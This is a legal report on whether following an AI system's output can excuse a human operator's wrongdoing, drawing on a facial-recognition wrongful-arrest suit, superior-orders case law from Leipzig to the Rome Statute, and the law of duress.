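# Can following an AI system's instruction excuse a human operator's wrongdoing?

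## What counts as an excuse, and what counts as an instruction

When a person carries out a harmful act that a computer system proposed or directed, the legal question is how much of the blame that person keeps. Courts have long dealt with similar questions when soldiers accused of crimes plead that a superior gave the order, and they have rules for defendants who acted under threat, by mistake, or on an official's bad advice. Police officers, drone crews, nurses and benefits clerks now act on the output of software, some of it artificial intelligence (AI), and some of that output is wrong. In this report, the operator is the person who carries out, approves or fails to stop the act. The deployer is the organisation that puts the system to use and sets the operator's duties, targets and penalties.

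A recent case from Kentucky is typical. In 2024 Alain Vizcay Osorio went to jail on suspicion of check fraud after facial recognition software matched him to the suspect. Prosecutors dropped the charges the next year, after Osorio showed that he was not at the bank when someone presented the check. He then sued Ryan Kilmer, a detective in the Florence Police Department. The complaint alleges that Kilmer relied on the match alone, although department policy treats a match as a lead, not proof of identity. Kilmer denies wrongdoing. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that in November 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss the suit and wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests based on nothing more than "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". No court has yet decided what Kilmer did. CBS News, in *Florida man blames wrongful arrest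 on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*, counted over a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years.

### Justification, excuse and mitigation

Suppose a detective did everything the complaint alleges and faces a charge of unlawful imprisonment. The detective answers, "The system said it was him." A defence lawyer could base three different pleas on that answer.

A justification is a reason why an act that is normally wrong is permitted in the circumstances. Police may lawfully arrest a person who turns out to be innocent if they had good enough grounds at the time. If the match amounted to such grounds, Osorio was very unlucky, but the arrest was lawful and the detective is not guilty.

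With an excuse, the arrest is still wrong, but there is a reason not to blame or punish the person who made it. For example, the department may have assured the detective that a colleague had already checked the match against the bank's video, and anyone in that office would have believed it. The verdict is again not guilty, but this time someone has wronged Osorio.

Mitigation is a reason to punish less. The detective is still guilty, but the judge passes a lighter sentence because of the pressure or the false assurance. The charter of the Nuremberg tribunal, which tried the Nazi leadership after the Second World War, allowed orders from a superior to count only as mitigation.

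Justification and excuse both end in acquittal, but they have different consequences for other people, as Vallini (2026) shows in *Guidance Orders, Coercive Orders*, a chapter on obedience in international criminal law. A justification makes the act lawful, so nobody may use force in self-defence against it, helping with it is also lawful, and the person who suffers it has no claim to compensation. If a criminal order justified the act, a woman who killed a soldier as he carried out an order to rape her would be liable for murder, and the officer who gave the order would be hard to punish. An excuse has none of these effects, because it applies only to the subordinate. Vallini concludes that a criminal order can never justify an act.

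The same reasoning applies at least as strongly to software. A face match can be part of the evidence that gives an officer lawful grounds to act, but then the evidence justifies the action, and the machine's instruction adds no further justification. Whether the action is called justified or merely excused also matters to the next operator. The textbook chapter *Justification versus Excuse* warns that a legal system that confuses the two may present improper but excusable conduct as proper. That error would spread quickly if it involved an AI system used by thousands of officers.

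### States of mind, and three kinds of responsibility

Pleas of justification and excuse follow an admission or a finding that the defendant committed the offence, as Ferzan (2011) explains in *Justification and Excuse*. An operator can often argue before that point that the offence requires a guilty state of mind and that what the screen showed kept them from forming one. Strictly, this argument denies the offence, but it is also an excuse in the broad sense, because the act remains wrong and the person escapes punishment for it.

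The *Model Penal Code*, a template that the American Law Institute drafted for US states, distinguishes four such states of mind. Pennsylvania's statute, *General requirements of culpability*, uses the same four with almost the same names.

- *Intention* (the code's word is "purposely"): the person's conscious object is to do the act or bring about the result. A detective wants an innocent rival in jail and uses a false match to put him there.
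- *Knowledge*: the person is aware of the relevant facts, or practically certain of the result. A detective has seen proof that the suspect was elsewhere and arrests him on the match anyway.
- *Recklessness*: the person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk. A detective knows that the software often picks out lookalikes and skips the check.
- *Negligence*: the person should have been aware of such a risk and was not. It never crosses a detective's mind that the software might be wrong, though any reasonable detective would have wondered.

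For both recklessness and negligence, the code also requires a gross departure from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would have behaved, so an ordinary slip is not enough.

Most operators who harm someone on a machine's instruction will fall somewhere around recklessness or negligence, depending on whether they noticed the risk. A confident output can stop them from noticing it. Two rules in the code make this difference important. Where a statute names no state of mind, the prosecution must prove at least recklessness. And a person who is aware that a fact is highly probable is treated as knowing it, unless they believe the opposite. An operator who sincerely trusted the output therefore has a good answer to many serious charges, while one who felt uneasy and approved the act anyway may have none. This awkwardly favours the operator who thought least, until the law adds an offence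 that requires only negligence.

All this concerns criminal responsibility, in which the state prosecutes, must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and punishes. In a civil case, the injured person sues whoever caused the injury, usually for money. The standard of proof is lower, and carelessness is often enough. Osorio's suit is civil, for false arrest and malicious prosecution. The parties dispute, among other things, whether Kilmer has qualified immunity, a US doctrine that protects officials from paying damages unless they violated clearly established law. The judge held that it does not protect Kilmer at this stage. Disciplinary responsibility is to the employer, for breaking its rules.

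A person can bear one of the three kinds of responsibility for an act without bearing the others. *Facial Recognition* (2023), a policy document for Kentucky police, provides that a proven breach can lead only to administrative action under the laws on employee discipline, and that the policy does not enlarge an officer's civil liability. An officer who skipped a required check might therefore lose the job without owing the arrested person anything for breaching the policy. An excuse that defeats a criminal charge can also leave a duty to compensate in place, as Vallini points out for soldiers who obey criminal orders. It therefore helps to ask which kind of responsibility a proposed excuse would remove.

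### Four kinds of machine instruction

"The computer told me to" can describe four very different situations. In the weakest case, the system only provides information. It reports that two photographs look alike, or that a patient's potassium is low, without recommending a response.

A recommendation also proposes an action. In one US Border Patrol programme, software goes through licence-plate reader records, labels some vehicles "suspicious" based on their driving patterns, and flags them for a stop. *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* (Laperruque, 2026) describes the programme and cites a woman's account of a similar stop in September 2025. She said an officer pulled her over during a road trip across several states and gave her driving pattern as the reason.

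An employer's directive goes further, because it requires staff to follow the AI system's output. A hospital might require its nurses to give the dose a program calculates unless a doctor signs an override. A nurse who gives a different dose without an override breaks the hospital's rules, though not necessarily the law.

A legal directive is an output that the law requires people to follow, whether or not they work for anyone. For example, a driver must stop at a red traffic light even if the road is empty and no police officer is in sight.

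Whether an AI system's output is information, a recommendation or a directive depends on how the employer requires operators to treat it. "Stop this vehicle" is a recommendation if agents may freely ignore it, and an employer's directive if the agency disciplines those who do. In the Kentucky case, if the complaint is right, under department policy the match was only information, but the detective treated it as proof. An operator who does that can hardly claim to have been following an order. When an employer requires operators to do what the screen says, they are obeying a human order, and this accounts for a good deal of what looks like obedience to a machine.

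### Guidance and coercion

Vallini's chapter helps identify what is missing when an instruction comes only from a machine. According to the chapter, an order affects its recipient in two ways, usually at once. Its guidance function is to tell the recipient what is right or true. When ordinary rules seem to have broken down, as in a war, an order provides a clear rule of behaviour and some comfort. It lets the recipient shift responsibility onto whoever issued it. It can also, through euphemism, make the act seem to serve a greater good.

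The coercive function is to penalize refusal or make it difficult. Threats do this openly, with penalties ranging from a reprimand to a firing squad, while discipline does it less visibly. Armies use repetition, close monitoring and the denial of discretion to train people to carry out commands almost automatically, which Vallini calls "instinctive obedience".

Vallini writes only about orders from human beings, so applying the distinction to software is a further step, though a short one for guidance. A match score or a red label gives the operator a clear answer in an unclear situation and a way to shift responsibility elsewhere. Vagle (2026), in *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability*, discusses police reliance on AI in terms of "cognitive surrender", roughly the habit of letting a system's answer replace one's own thinking, and stresses that these systems have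 no agency.

Guidance can mislead a person about the facts or about the law. Vallini gives the example of a pilot who bombs what a superior has described as a weapons depot and kills civilians whose presence the pilot could not have perceived. Vallini considers such factual mistakes rare, because commanders normally want subordinates to understand what they are doing. More often, a soldier knows the facts but wrongly believes that the order makes the act lawful. With software, factual mistakes are probably the more common kind. A false face match, for example, misleads a detective about a suspect's identity. Some outputs can mislead people about both the facts and the law. The label "suspicious" describes a driving pattern but also resembles the legal finding an officer needs before making a stop, which is why Laperruque calls it "synthetic suspicion".

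A program has no rank, and nobody is obliged to obey it merely because it has produced an output. Walker-Munro writes in *Autonomous systems, superior orders and manifest unlawfulness* that military orders must carry both "moral" and "legal" weight. An output has legal weight only if an employer or a legislature has given it some. They also set the penalties for refusal. For example, the deployer may take away the bonus or job of a clerk who overrides the system too often. Even then, the pressure may do little to excuse the clerk in court, since on Vallini's account ordinary workplace or military discipline falls short of duress, the defence for people who act under a grave and unlawful threat.

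The contrast is less clear, though, because instinctive obedience does not require a threat. It develops from routine, standardisation, monitoring and lack of time, all of which a deployer can build into a job approving a queue of cases on a screen. Experiments and field reports are needed to establish whether people in such jobs come to obey as trained soldiers do. If they do, a machine's output would have more coercive force than its lack of rank implies.

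### Three possible answers

The strictest view is that following a machine's instruction is never an excuse, because the operator is the last person who could have stopped the act and no tradition of command obliges anyone to defer to a program. If it were an excuse, an organisation could also obtain immunity for its staff by buying software. The Kentucky ruling supports this view less than it might seem to, because the judge addressed whether an AI's conclusion can make an arrest lawful, which is a question of justification rather than excuse, and whether the suit could proceed. A court could accept the whole ruling and still excuse an operator whom someone had badly misled.

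A more moderate answer is that an instruction excuses the operator only through existing defences, above all mistake. Vallini's treatment of the misled pilot points this way. The pilot is excused because he did not understand what he was doing, whether the error began with his own perception or with someone's order. The order is at most evidence that he really was mistaken. The same reasoning seems to apply when a targeting system replaces the superior. But the defence does little for an operator who half-doubted the output and had neither the time nor the standing to refuse, because he was not quite mistaken.

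The third answer focuses on that operator. It holds that operators are often scapegoats, that they deserve wider excuses than the law now gives them, and that liability should move to deployers and developers. Vallini raises a similar worry that international trials can concentrate scarce resources on the lowest-ranking perpetrators while more appropriate targets escape the threat of punishment. In *Code of War*, Bechrakis (2026) asks who bears responsibility when private designers shape the use of force "upstream", long before anyone reaches a battlefield. International criminal law has some ways to hold such people liable. *Modes of Liability for AI Enabled Crimes* lists several, including committing a crime through another person, aiding and abetting, and a superior's responsibility for failing to prevent or punish a subordinate's crime.

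The third answer claims both that operators lack real control and that somebody else had it and can be held liable. These claims need separate support. An excuse for the operator, unlike a justification, leaves the act wrong, so somebody else could still be liable for it. But someone must prove the deployer's own fault under a rule that covers it. If that fails, the wider excuse leaves a person in Osorio's position with nobody to hold responsible.

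## Superior orders in trials and statutes

The defence of superior orders is the plea that the accused obeyed an order from someone entitled to command. Most defendants who raise it are soldiers, because the law puts them in an awkward position. *The soldier's dilemma* (Corbishley, 2023) opens with the jurist A. V. Dicey's remark that a court martial may shoot a soldier for disobeying an order, while a judge and jury may hang the same soldier for obeying it.

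Corbishley distinguishes three ways the law has treated obedience to superior orders. Under *respondeat superior* ("let the superior answer"), only the commander is liable. Under absolute liability, obedience is never a defence. Under conditional liability, obedience is a defence unless the order was obviously unlawful or the subordinate knew it was unlawful. The test of obviousness is called manifest illegality, and courts have spent a century working out what has to be obvious and to whom.

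### Two hospital ships

After the First World War, the Allies let Germany try some of its own suspects before its Supreme Court in Leipzig. Neuner (2014), in *When Justice Is Left to the Losers*, counts twelve trials, in which the court convicted ten of seventeen defendants. Two of the trials concerned U-boat officers and British hospital ships. Under Paragraph 47 of the German Military Penal Code, which governed both, the superior alone was responsible for a crime committed on orders, unless the subordinate had gone beyond the order or knew that it called for a crime.

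Karl Neumann commanded a U-boat in the Mediterranean. In May 1917 he followed the hospital ship *Dover Castle* for five hours in clear weather, torpedoed it, surfaced an hour later and sank it with a second torpedo. Six men died. Neumann admitted everything, including that he had recognised the vessel as a hospital ship. According to Papers Past's *U-Boat Commander*, a 1921 newspaper report of the trial, his superiors had told him that Britain was misusing hospital ships to carry troops and munitions, and that Germany had therefore stopped observing the Hague Convention that protected them. The German government had announced the change to the Allies, and its Admiralty had ordered commanders to sink hospital ships wherever they found them.

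Even the prosecutor argued for acquittal, and the court agreed. According to a Reuter report in Papers Past, the court acquitted Neumann because he had a duty to obey. Another report in Papers Past adds that the court found he had not exceeded his orders in the slightest. *The Dostler Case* (1949), a law report by the United Nations War Crimes Commission, explains more fully that, based on what his superiors told him, Neumann was entitled to believe the sinking was a legitimate reprisal, an otherwise unlawful act done in response to an enemy's violation of the laws of war.

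The *Llandovery Castle* case began similarly. In June 1918 Helmut Patzig, commanding U-86, torpedoed the hospital ship off Ireland, far outside the zone in which German orders allowed such attacks. He suspected it was carrying American airmen. The Germans questioned people from a lifeboat and found nothing to support his suspicion. Patzig then sent most of his crew below, kept two officers, Ludwig Dithmar and John Boldt, on deck with a gunner, and had the lifeboats shelled. The court concluded that he wanted to stop news of the sinking from reaching Britain. Of the 258 people aboard the ship, 24 survived.

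Dithmar and Boldt knew much more than Neumann did. They knew from the questioning that the people in the boats were defenceless, and there is no sign that anyone had told them it was lawful to kill shipwrecked people. The court accepted that subordinates need not question orders and can normally assume they are legal, but said this does not apply when everybody, including the accused, knows that an order is illegal. The judges thought this was one of those rare cases.

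The court sentenced both men to four years' imprisonment for helping Patzig to kill. It treated their habit of obedience as a mitigating factor, since refusing a commander on a submarine would have taken exceptional resolve. Both men later escaped, and Neuner reports that in 1928 another panel of the same court quashed their convictions in closed session and acquitted them. Lawyers nevertheless continue to cite the 1921 reasoning.

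### Nuremberg and the return of ignorance

Until 1944, the British and American military manuals stated that soldiers would not be punished for war crimes they committed on orders. Both countries then changed the text. According to the United Nations War Crimes Commission, the new British version ruled out immunity in principle, while the American one let a court treat orders as either a defence or mitigation. Article 8 of the Nuremberg Charter, which the Allies signed in August 1945, took the stricter position and allowed orders to count only as mitigation.

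This rule suited the ministers, generals and party leaders on trial, because Vallini argues that their rank justified presuming they knew the orders were criminal. It was harder to apply to people of lower rank, and judges soon accepted ignorance as an excuse again. In the Hostages Trial of 1948, which the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) includes in its casebook, American judges said that a subordinate who could not reasonably have known that an order was illegal lacks the wrongful intent that a crime requires. Vallini also cites the High Command case of the same year, in which the judges excused generals who had passed on orders to use prisoners of war to build fortifications, because the law on that point was unclear.

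A false claim of reprisal had worked as a defence for Neumann, but it did not save General Anton Dostler. In 1944 Dostler ordered the shooting, without trial, of fifteen captured American soldiers. At his trial in Rome the next year, he relied on an order from Hitler that described the killing of commandos as retaliation for Allied methods. The military commission sentenced him to death without giving reasons. In its notes on the case, the War Crimes Commission said that the Geneva Convention of 1929 had banned reprisals against prisoners, so no soldier, and least of all a general, could claim to have thought them lawful. Dostler had also gone beyond Hitler's order, which told troops who received captured commandos through other channels to hand them to the security service rather than shoot them.

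### The black flag and the ordinary soldier

An Israeli military court wrote the best-known description of a manifestly unlawful order. On 29 October 1956, as the Suez war began, the Israeli army moved the curfew in Arab villages near the Jordanian border up to 5 p.m. Many villagers were still at work and could not have heard about the change. Major Shmuel Melinki of the border police passed on an order to shoot anyone found outside after that hour. At Kafr Qasim, his men killed nearly fifty people, including children, most of them on their way home.

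The court convicted eight of the men in 1958. Judge Benjamin Halevy wrote that the unlawfulness of such an order should fly above it like a black flag warning that the act is prohibited. The illegality must be obvious from the order itself, not only to a lawyer, and must revolt anyone who is not blind or corrupt.

This test protects subordinates who miss a technical defect, because they can hardly consult a lawyer before every action, but not those who carry out an obvious atrocity and claim not to have noticed anything wrong. The sentences ran from seven to seventeen years, though appeals and pardons shortened them and all the men were free by 1960. Issachar Shadmi, the brigade commander who had imposed the curfew, stood trial separately. The judges convicted him only of exceeding his authority and fined him one small coin.

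The American counterpart arose from the massacre at My Lai in South Vietnam, where US soldiers killed several hundred unarmed villagers in March 1968. Lieutenant William Calley, who led a platoon there, said his company commander, Captain Ernest Medina, had ordered the killings. Medina denied it. At Calley's court martial in 1971, the judge instructed the jury that obedience to an unlawful order is an excuse unless the accused knew the order was unlawful or "a man of ordinary sense and understanding" would have known this in the circumstances. The jury found Calley guilty of murdering at least 22 people.

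On appeal, Calley's lawyers objected to the second exception. They argued that the army recruits people of very different abilities, and that it is unfair to hold the least capable to the standard of the average person. They said an order should stop excusing a soldier only if its illegality would be clear to a person of "the commonest understanding". In 1973 the US Court of Military Appeals decided that the choice between the two standards did not affect the case, because even the most ignorant soldier in Vietnam would have known that he could not kill infants and unresisting captives. Chief Judge William Darden dissented. He thought the ordinary standard was too strict for combat, and would have let a new jury decide the case under the standard Calley's lawyers proposed.

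The court could avoid the problem because the facts were so extreme. The problem would matter in a case where a well-trained sergeant would see that an order was illegal but a confused recruit would not. Calley was the only person convicted over My Lai, and after several sentence reductions he spent about three years in custody, mostly under house arrest.

### Article 33, condition by condition

The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court, contains a more detailed rule. Under Article 33, a person who commits a crime on the orders of a government or a superior, military or civilian, is still responsible for it unless they meet all three conditions of an exception. The court examined these conditions in June 2024 when it convicted Al Hassan, a member of the Islamic police in Timbuktu during the jihadist occupation of 2012. Vallini analyses the ruling in detail.

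The accused must first have been legally obliged to obey. The order can be written or oral, explicit or implied, and it can be addressed to a group identified by its functions. A civilian hierarchy can qualify, but only if it works much like a military one. Vallini illustrates the point with an Italian case about the *Asso 28*, a civilian ship whose captain had rescued 101 people at sea. The captain took them to Libyan waters and handed them over to the coastguard there, on the instructions of a man who called himself a Libyan customs officer. The Italian courts convicted the captain, who had no formal duty to obey that man. The article's wording also implies that the superior is a person or a government, not a machine.

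The second condition is that the accused did not actually know the order was unlawful. This is an unusual concession, since ignorance of the law is normally no excuse under Article 32 of the statute. A soldier who knows the order is criminal cannot use Article 33, however strong the habit of obedience. If someone threatened to kill the soldier for refusing, the relevant defence is duress, under Article 31.

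Finally, the order must not have been manifestly unlawful. The court considers whether a reasonable person in the circumstances would have found it obviously unlawful. Vallini argues that this person should have the accused's rank, training and knowledge and face the same pressures. Under this standard, a general would hardly ever pass the test, but a badly trained private in a situation too complicated for them might.

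Article 33 adds that orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity are always manifestly unlawful, so in practice the defence is available mainly for war crimes. The Al Hassan judgment narrows it further by treating an order as manifestly unlawful if the same act is both a war crime and a crime against humanity. Vallini defends this distinction between the types of crime. War permits a good deal of violence, so recognising a war crime can require a judgement about targets, necessity or proportion. A soldier who joins a systematic attack on civilians needs no such judgement to see that the attack is wrong.

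The court also read Article 33 literally, saying that it is available to a person who commits a crime but not to one who merely assists. This part of the ruling is harder to defend. Vallini calls the result paradoxical because a soldier who fired on civilians could plead obedience, while the one who drove the truck could not.

Of the Leipzig defendants, Dithmar and Boldt would fail the second and third conditions, because they knew that killing people in lifeboats was a crime and anyone else would have known it too. Neumann had a duty to obey and apparently believed his superiors, so his case would depend on whether a reasonable naval officer would have recognised that the supposed reprisal was a crime.

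### National rules

Countries also apply their own versions of the defence to their soldiers. Australia's Defence Force Discipline Act, which Walker-Munro quotes, excuses a person who obeyed an unlawful order if that person did not know it was unlawful and "could not reasonably be expected to have known". This is stricter than Article 33. Suppose an officer orders a soldier to search a civilian's phone, and a briefing the month before explained that such searches are forbidden. The illegality may not be manifest, but a soldier who attended the briefing could reasonably be expected to know about it, so the Australian rule would give no protection where the test of manifest illegality might. The act covers offences against military discipline, while Australia's Criminal Code covers war crimes and uses conditions close to those of Article 33.

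Walker-Munro derives practical duties from the Australian rule. Soldiers may presume that an order is lawful if nothing about it is clearly illegal and it falls within the superior's competence. They must ask for clarification if the order is ambiguous and refuse it if obeying would clearly involve illegal conduct. Expectations depend on the soldier's rank and experience and on whether there is an emergency.

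Sergio (2026), in *Fulfilment of duty and unlawful orders*, explains that Italian law requires a soldier who thinks an order breaks the regulations to tell the superior who gave it. If the superior confirms the order, the soldier must carry it out and, on Sergio's reading, is then exempt from liability. But if carrying it out would manifestly be a crime, the soldier must refuse and report the matter. In the trial over the Fosse Ardeatine massacre, in which German forces killed 335 people near Rome in 1944, the Italian courts defined a manifestly criminal order as one that the average person would recognise at once as criminal through ordinary experience, common sense and a normal sense of humanity.

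Sergio, a military prosecutor, describes recent Italian cases in which soldiers wrote false reports about events on duty and said that their superiors had told them to. The courts applied the same test as in massacre cases and rejected the defence every time, because the orders were manifestly criminal.

In the United States, the duty to refuse became a political fight in November 2025, when six Democratic members of Congress released a video telling service members that they could refuse illegal orders. The Defense Department tried to punish one of them, Senator Mark Kelly, a retired navy captain, by reducing his retirement rank. In February 2026 a federal judge, Richard Leon, blocked the attempt on free-speech grounds, so the ruling did not settle when a soldier must disobey. The department's *Law of War Manual* gives more guidance, using an order to fire on the shipwrecked, as in the *Llandovery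 Castle* case, as its example of a clearly illegal order.

### Does the defence have a purpose of its own?

Some lawyers think superior orders is only a label for other defences, chiefly mistake and duress. Yoram Dinstein analysed it along these lines in an influential 1965 book. On this view, a court needs to examine the mistake or the threat, and the order is just part of the evidence.

Vallini agrees about factual mistakes and duress, but argues that this leaves out the instinctive obedience that armies train into soldiers. The training keeps the question of lawfulness from coming up, so a soldier may obey without having concluded that the order is lawful and without fearing punishment. Armies have legitimate reasons for developing this habit, since hesitation in combat can get people killed, and they often deny subordinates the time, authority and procedures to examine an order.

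According to Vallini, it would be unfair to train soldiers this way and then judge their legal mistakes as strictly as those of a civilian who had time to get advice. It would also be impractical, because no army could adopt a rule that made disobedience normal. The law therefore has to accept prompt obedience as the norm and define exceptions. This is why a mistake about the law, which rarely excuses anyone else, can excuse a soldier unless the order was manifestly illegal.

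The first condition of Article 33, that the accused had a legal duty to obey, supports this account. If only the mistake mattered, that duty would be irrelevant, because a volunteer who trusted a commander could be just as mistaken as a conscript.

The second condition, however, is a problem for it. If trained obedience were an excuse in itself, it should also help a soldier who knows that the act is criminal but obeys by reflex. The Leipzig judges found that Dithmar and Boldt had acquired a habit of obedience they could not shake off, but treated this only as mitigation. Vallini replies that knowing one is committing a crime is such a strong reason to stop that the law must require the soldier to resist. That may be right, but then the training does not excuse anyone by itself and only makes the law more forgiving of ignorance. This more modest reading fits Vallini's own description of Article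 33 as a special case of mistake about the law.

Vallini acknowledges that in an individual case a court can hardly tell reflex from fear. The argument from training can also be misapplied. In 1948 a military court in Rome tried Herbert Kappler, the SS officer who had organised the Fosse Ardeatine massacre. The judges doubted that he had knowingly obeyed an unlawful order, partly because his organisation had accustomed him to prompt obedience, and they convicted him only of the killings that went beyond the order. Vallini rejects this use of the argument as untenable because the massacre was so grossly criminal. The excuse has to exclude manifestly illegal orders, because otherwise it would most help members of the most fanatical organisations.

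### Can people in the middle of an atrocity see the flag?

The test of manifest illegality assumes that the worst orders are the easiest to recognise. Alette Smeulers (2019) disputes this in *Why Serious International Crimes Might Not Seem "Manifestly Unlawful" to Low-level Perpetrators*. Vallini draws on this work to explain how ordinary people come to carry out criminal orders. They adapt to the rules of their group. Euphemisms such as the Nazis' "final solution" hide what is happening, and propaganda presents the victims as a threat. With repetition, acts that first disgusted them become routine. Soldiers and police officers also use force as part of their job, so they have to recognise where permitted violence ends, which is harder than seeing that violence is wrong.

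If this is correct, the automatic rule for genocide and crimes against humanity is the part of Article 33 most open to criticism. States tend to prepare for such crimes with years of propaganda and changes to the law, so a low-ranking participant may be less likely to see anything unlawful in the crimes than in an isolated order to shoot a prisoner.

Vallini answers that international criminal law exists to counteract this kind of disorientation. If it accepted the resulting ignorance as an excuse, a regime could protect its followers from punishment by indoctrinating them. The Italian legislature had a similar concern. Sergio reports that an early draft of the military code made liability depend on whether the subordinate realised the act was a crime. The drafters replaced this with an objective test because a subjective one would have made the provision largely useless.

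Some evidence also suggests that people close to an atrocity can recognise it. The crew of U-86 were deeply depressed for days after the shelling, and saw a later collision with a mine as punishment for it. Officers under Dostler telephoned during the night to try to save the American prisoners. Most platoons in the villages around Kafr Qasim held their fire, although the same curfew order applied there. At My Lai, the American helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson landed between the soldiers and a group of villagers and got the villagers out.

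But these were single events, and several of the people who objected were officers or stood slightly apart from the unit doing the killing. We can learn little from them about a guard in the third year of a genocide, to whom Smeulers's argument applies best. One can defend the objective test as a necessary rule without believing that everyone it condemns could have recognized that their orders were unlawful. Changing the conditions in which people receive orders may be a more useful response. Vallini tentatively suggests that commanders' duty to prevent crimes, under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, could include training subordinates to question orders and giving them procedures for doing so.

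## Duress, mistake and reliance on official advice

An operator who took instructions from a program rather than a superior is unlikely to succeed in pleading superior orders. The remaining defences, which are open to anyone, are duress, mistake and officially induced error. The last of these protects people who broke the law because a competent official told them the act was lawful.

### Duress in the Rome Statute

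Article 31(1)(d) of the Rome Statute, which CJAD's *Duress* reproduces in full, excuses a person who meets these requirements:

- A threat of imminent death, or of continuing or imminent serious bodily harm, to that person or someone else caused the conduct.
- The person acted necessarily and reasonably to avoid the threat.
- The person did not intend to cause a greater harm than the one they were trying to avoid.

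The threat can come from other people or from "other circumstances beyond that person's control". Lawyers often call the second kind necessity, as when shipwrecked sailors face starvation. Because the article covers both, the defence does not require a human to have made the threat, which would matter if an AI system ever made one.

*The Defence of Duress* (Lubaale, 2025) compares the two cases in which the International Criminal Court has examined duress. The Lord's Resistance Army abducted Dominic Ongwen on his way to school in Uganda when he was, by some reports, about nine or ten. He rose to command one of its four brigades, and in 2021 the court convicted him of 61 crimes. He argued that he had lived under constant threat of death from the group's leader, Joseph Kony. The judges found no such threat at the time of the crimes, citing his rank, loyalty, career and chances to escape. They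 also held that the threatened harm must be due to happen "sufficiently soon", and that the threat must be real, not just in the accused's mind.

The majority in the Al Hassan case followed this reading. They added that Al Hassan had joined the occupiers of Timbuktu voluntarily and could not plead duress based on a danger he had chosen to face. Judge Antoine Mindua disagreed, saying a danger that could become real at any moment should be enough and that the accused's own perception matters.

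Lubaale criticises Mindua for citing little evidence but agrees that the rule on timing is too strict. Courts justify the rule by saying that anyone with time to spare can go to the police. That justification does not apply where no police force could protect the person. The requirement to act reasonably already excludes people who had a safe way out, so the strict rule mostly affects those who had none.

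In both cases the judges found no sufficient threat and stopped there, so the court has never explained how to compare the harms when a threatened person kills someone. An earlier tribunal debated that question most fully.

### The Erdemović appeal

In July 1995 Dražen Erdemović was a 23-year-old soldier of low rank in the Bosnian Serb army, which had just captured Srebrenica. His account appears in *Prosecutor v. Drazen Erdemovic* (1997), an appeal judgment of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY). On 16 July his commander sent him and seven others to a farm without telling them why. Buses then brought about 1,200 unarmed Muslim men and boys, and the soldiers shot them in groups of ten for five hours. Erdemović said he refused at first and was told "stand up, line up with them and we will kill you too". He had a wife and a baby son. He believed he had killed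 about seventy people.

He also described refusing a lieutenant colonel's order to help shoot another 500 men in a public building nearby. This time three comrades supported him, and he did not have to take part.

Erdemović pleaded guilty to a crime against humanity but said he had had no choice. The trial judges sentenced him to ten years. They did not count duress even as mitigation, because only his own testimony supported it. In October 1997 the appeal judges ruled, by three votes to two, that duress could never justify acquitting a soldier who had killed innocent people.

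The ICTY press release *Erdemovic case* (1997) summarises the judges' opinions. Judges Gabrielle Kirk McDonald and Lal Chand Vohrah found no settled international rule on whether duress is a defence to murder. Civil-law countries, such as France and Germany, generally allow it, while most common-law countries do not. The two judges therefore relied on policy. They reasoned that if duress were a complete defence, criminals could give their agents immunity by threatening them. They also argued that international law should protect the weak in wartime, and that it can expect more resistance from soldiers, whose job involves a risk of death, than from civilians. In their view, a court could reduce the sentence where the threat was real, if necessary to nothing. Judge Haopei Li agreed that duress could only mitigate the sentence.

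In *Separate and Dissenting Opinion of Judge Cassese*, the presiding judge, Cassese (1997), argued that the majority had drawn the wrong conclusion from its own finding. If international law has a general defence of duress and no special rule about killing, the general defence applies to killing too. He objected that filling the supposed gap with policy meant punishing people under a rule that did not exist when they acted.

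Cassese set out four conditions for duress. The accused must have faced an immediate threat of severe and irreparable harm to life or limb, had no adequate means of escape, and committed a crime not disproportionate to the threat. The accused must also not have brought the situation about voluntarily, for example by knowingly joining a unit that existed to commit such crimes. Someone who received a manifestly unlawful order must have refused it before giving in to the threat.

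Proportionality is the hardest of these to satisfy, since a judge can hardly rule that one person's death is a lesser evil than another's. But Cassese thought the comparison changes if the victims will die whatever the accused does. He imagined a van driver who unknowingly brings prisoners to an execution site, where the killers tell him to shoot one of the prisoners or be shot himself. If he refuses, he is killed and the prisoners still die. Judge Ninian Stephen, the other dissenter, similarly argued that when the old English authorities say a man should die rather than kill an innocent person, they assume his death would save that person.

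Cassese also rejected a reduced sentence as a solution. Even with a light sentence, a conviction means that the accused should have acted differently, and Cassese did not think the law could require people to die when their deaths would achieve nothing.

On blame, Cassese has the better argument. A threat of prison years later is also unlikely to deter someone with a gun to his head. The majority's strongest argument is that claims of duress are hard to verify. Every member of a firing squad can say that the others would have done the killing anyway, and many defendants have invented or exaggerated threats. Cassese himself had serious doubts about the facts in most of the post-war German cases that accepted duress. In the trial over the murder of fifty Allied airmen who had escaped from the camp Stalag Luft III, defence lawyers could not name anyone the Nazis had killed for refusing.

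However, when Erdemović pleaded guilty again, this time to a war crime, the new judges believed him. ICTY's *Drazen Erdemovic sentenced to 5 Years of imprisonment* (1998) reports that they found a real risk that his superiors would have killed him if he had refused, treated this as mitigation, and halved his sentence. Four months later, states adopted the Rome Statute, whose duress defence has no exception for killing, so a soldier in his position could at least raise duress at the International Criminal Court.

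### Murder, firmness and the fear of dismissal

English law still does not allow duress as a defence to murder. The leading case is *R v Howe*. According to the case note *R v Howe & Bannister*, Murray, aged 35, directed a group of younger men that included Howe, aged 19, and Bannister, aged 20. Howe and Bannister kicked and punched a 17-year-old, whom another member of the group then strangled. They had heard that they would suffer the same treatment if they disobeyed. The next night, on Murray's orders, they strangled a second victim. The House of Lords ruled in *Regina Respondent and Howe Appellant* (1987) that duress is no defence to murder, either for the killer or for someone who helps. The judges' main reason was that the law owes special protection to innocent life.

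Other common-law lawyers disagree. Australia's Attorney-General's Department reports that the committee behind the country's model criminal code saw no principled reason for the exception. The committee thought that requiring a reasonable belief in the threat and a reasonable response would keep murderers from using the defence lightly.

The duress defense in the US Model Penal Code has no exception for murder. The test is whether "a person of reasonable firmness" in the defendant's situation would have been unable to resist. The textbook *Understanding Criminal Law* (2022) quotes the code's official commentary, which calls it hypocritical to impose a standard that judges are not prepared to say they could meet themselves. The commentary that the Hawaii State Legislature publishes with its similar statute says that criminal law should not condemn what most people would do in the same circumstances.

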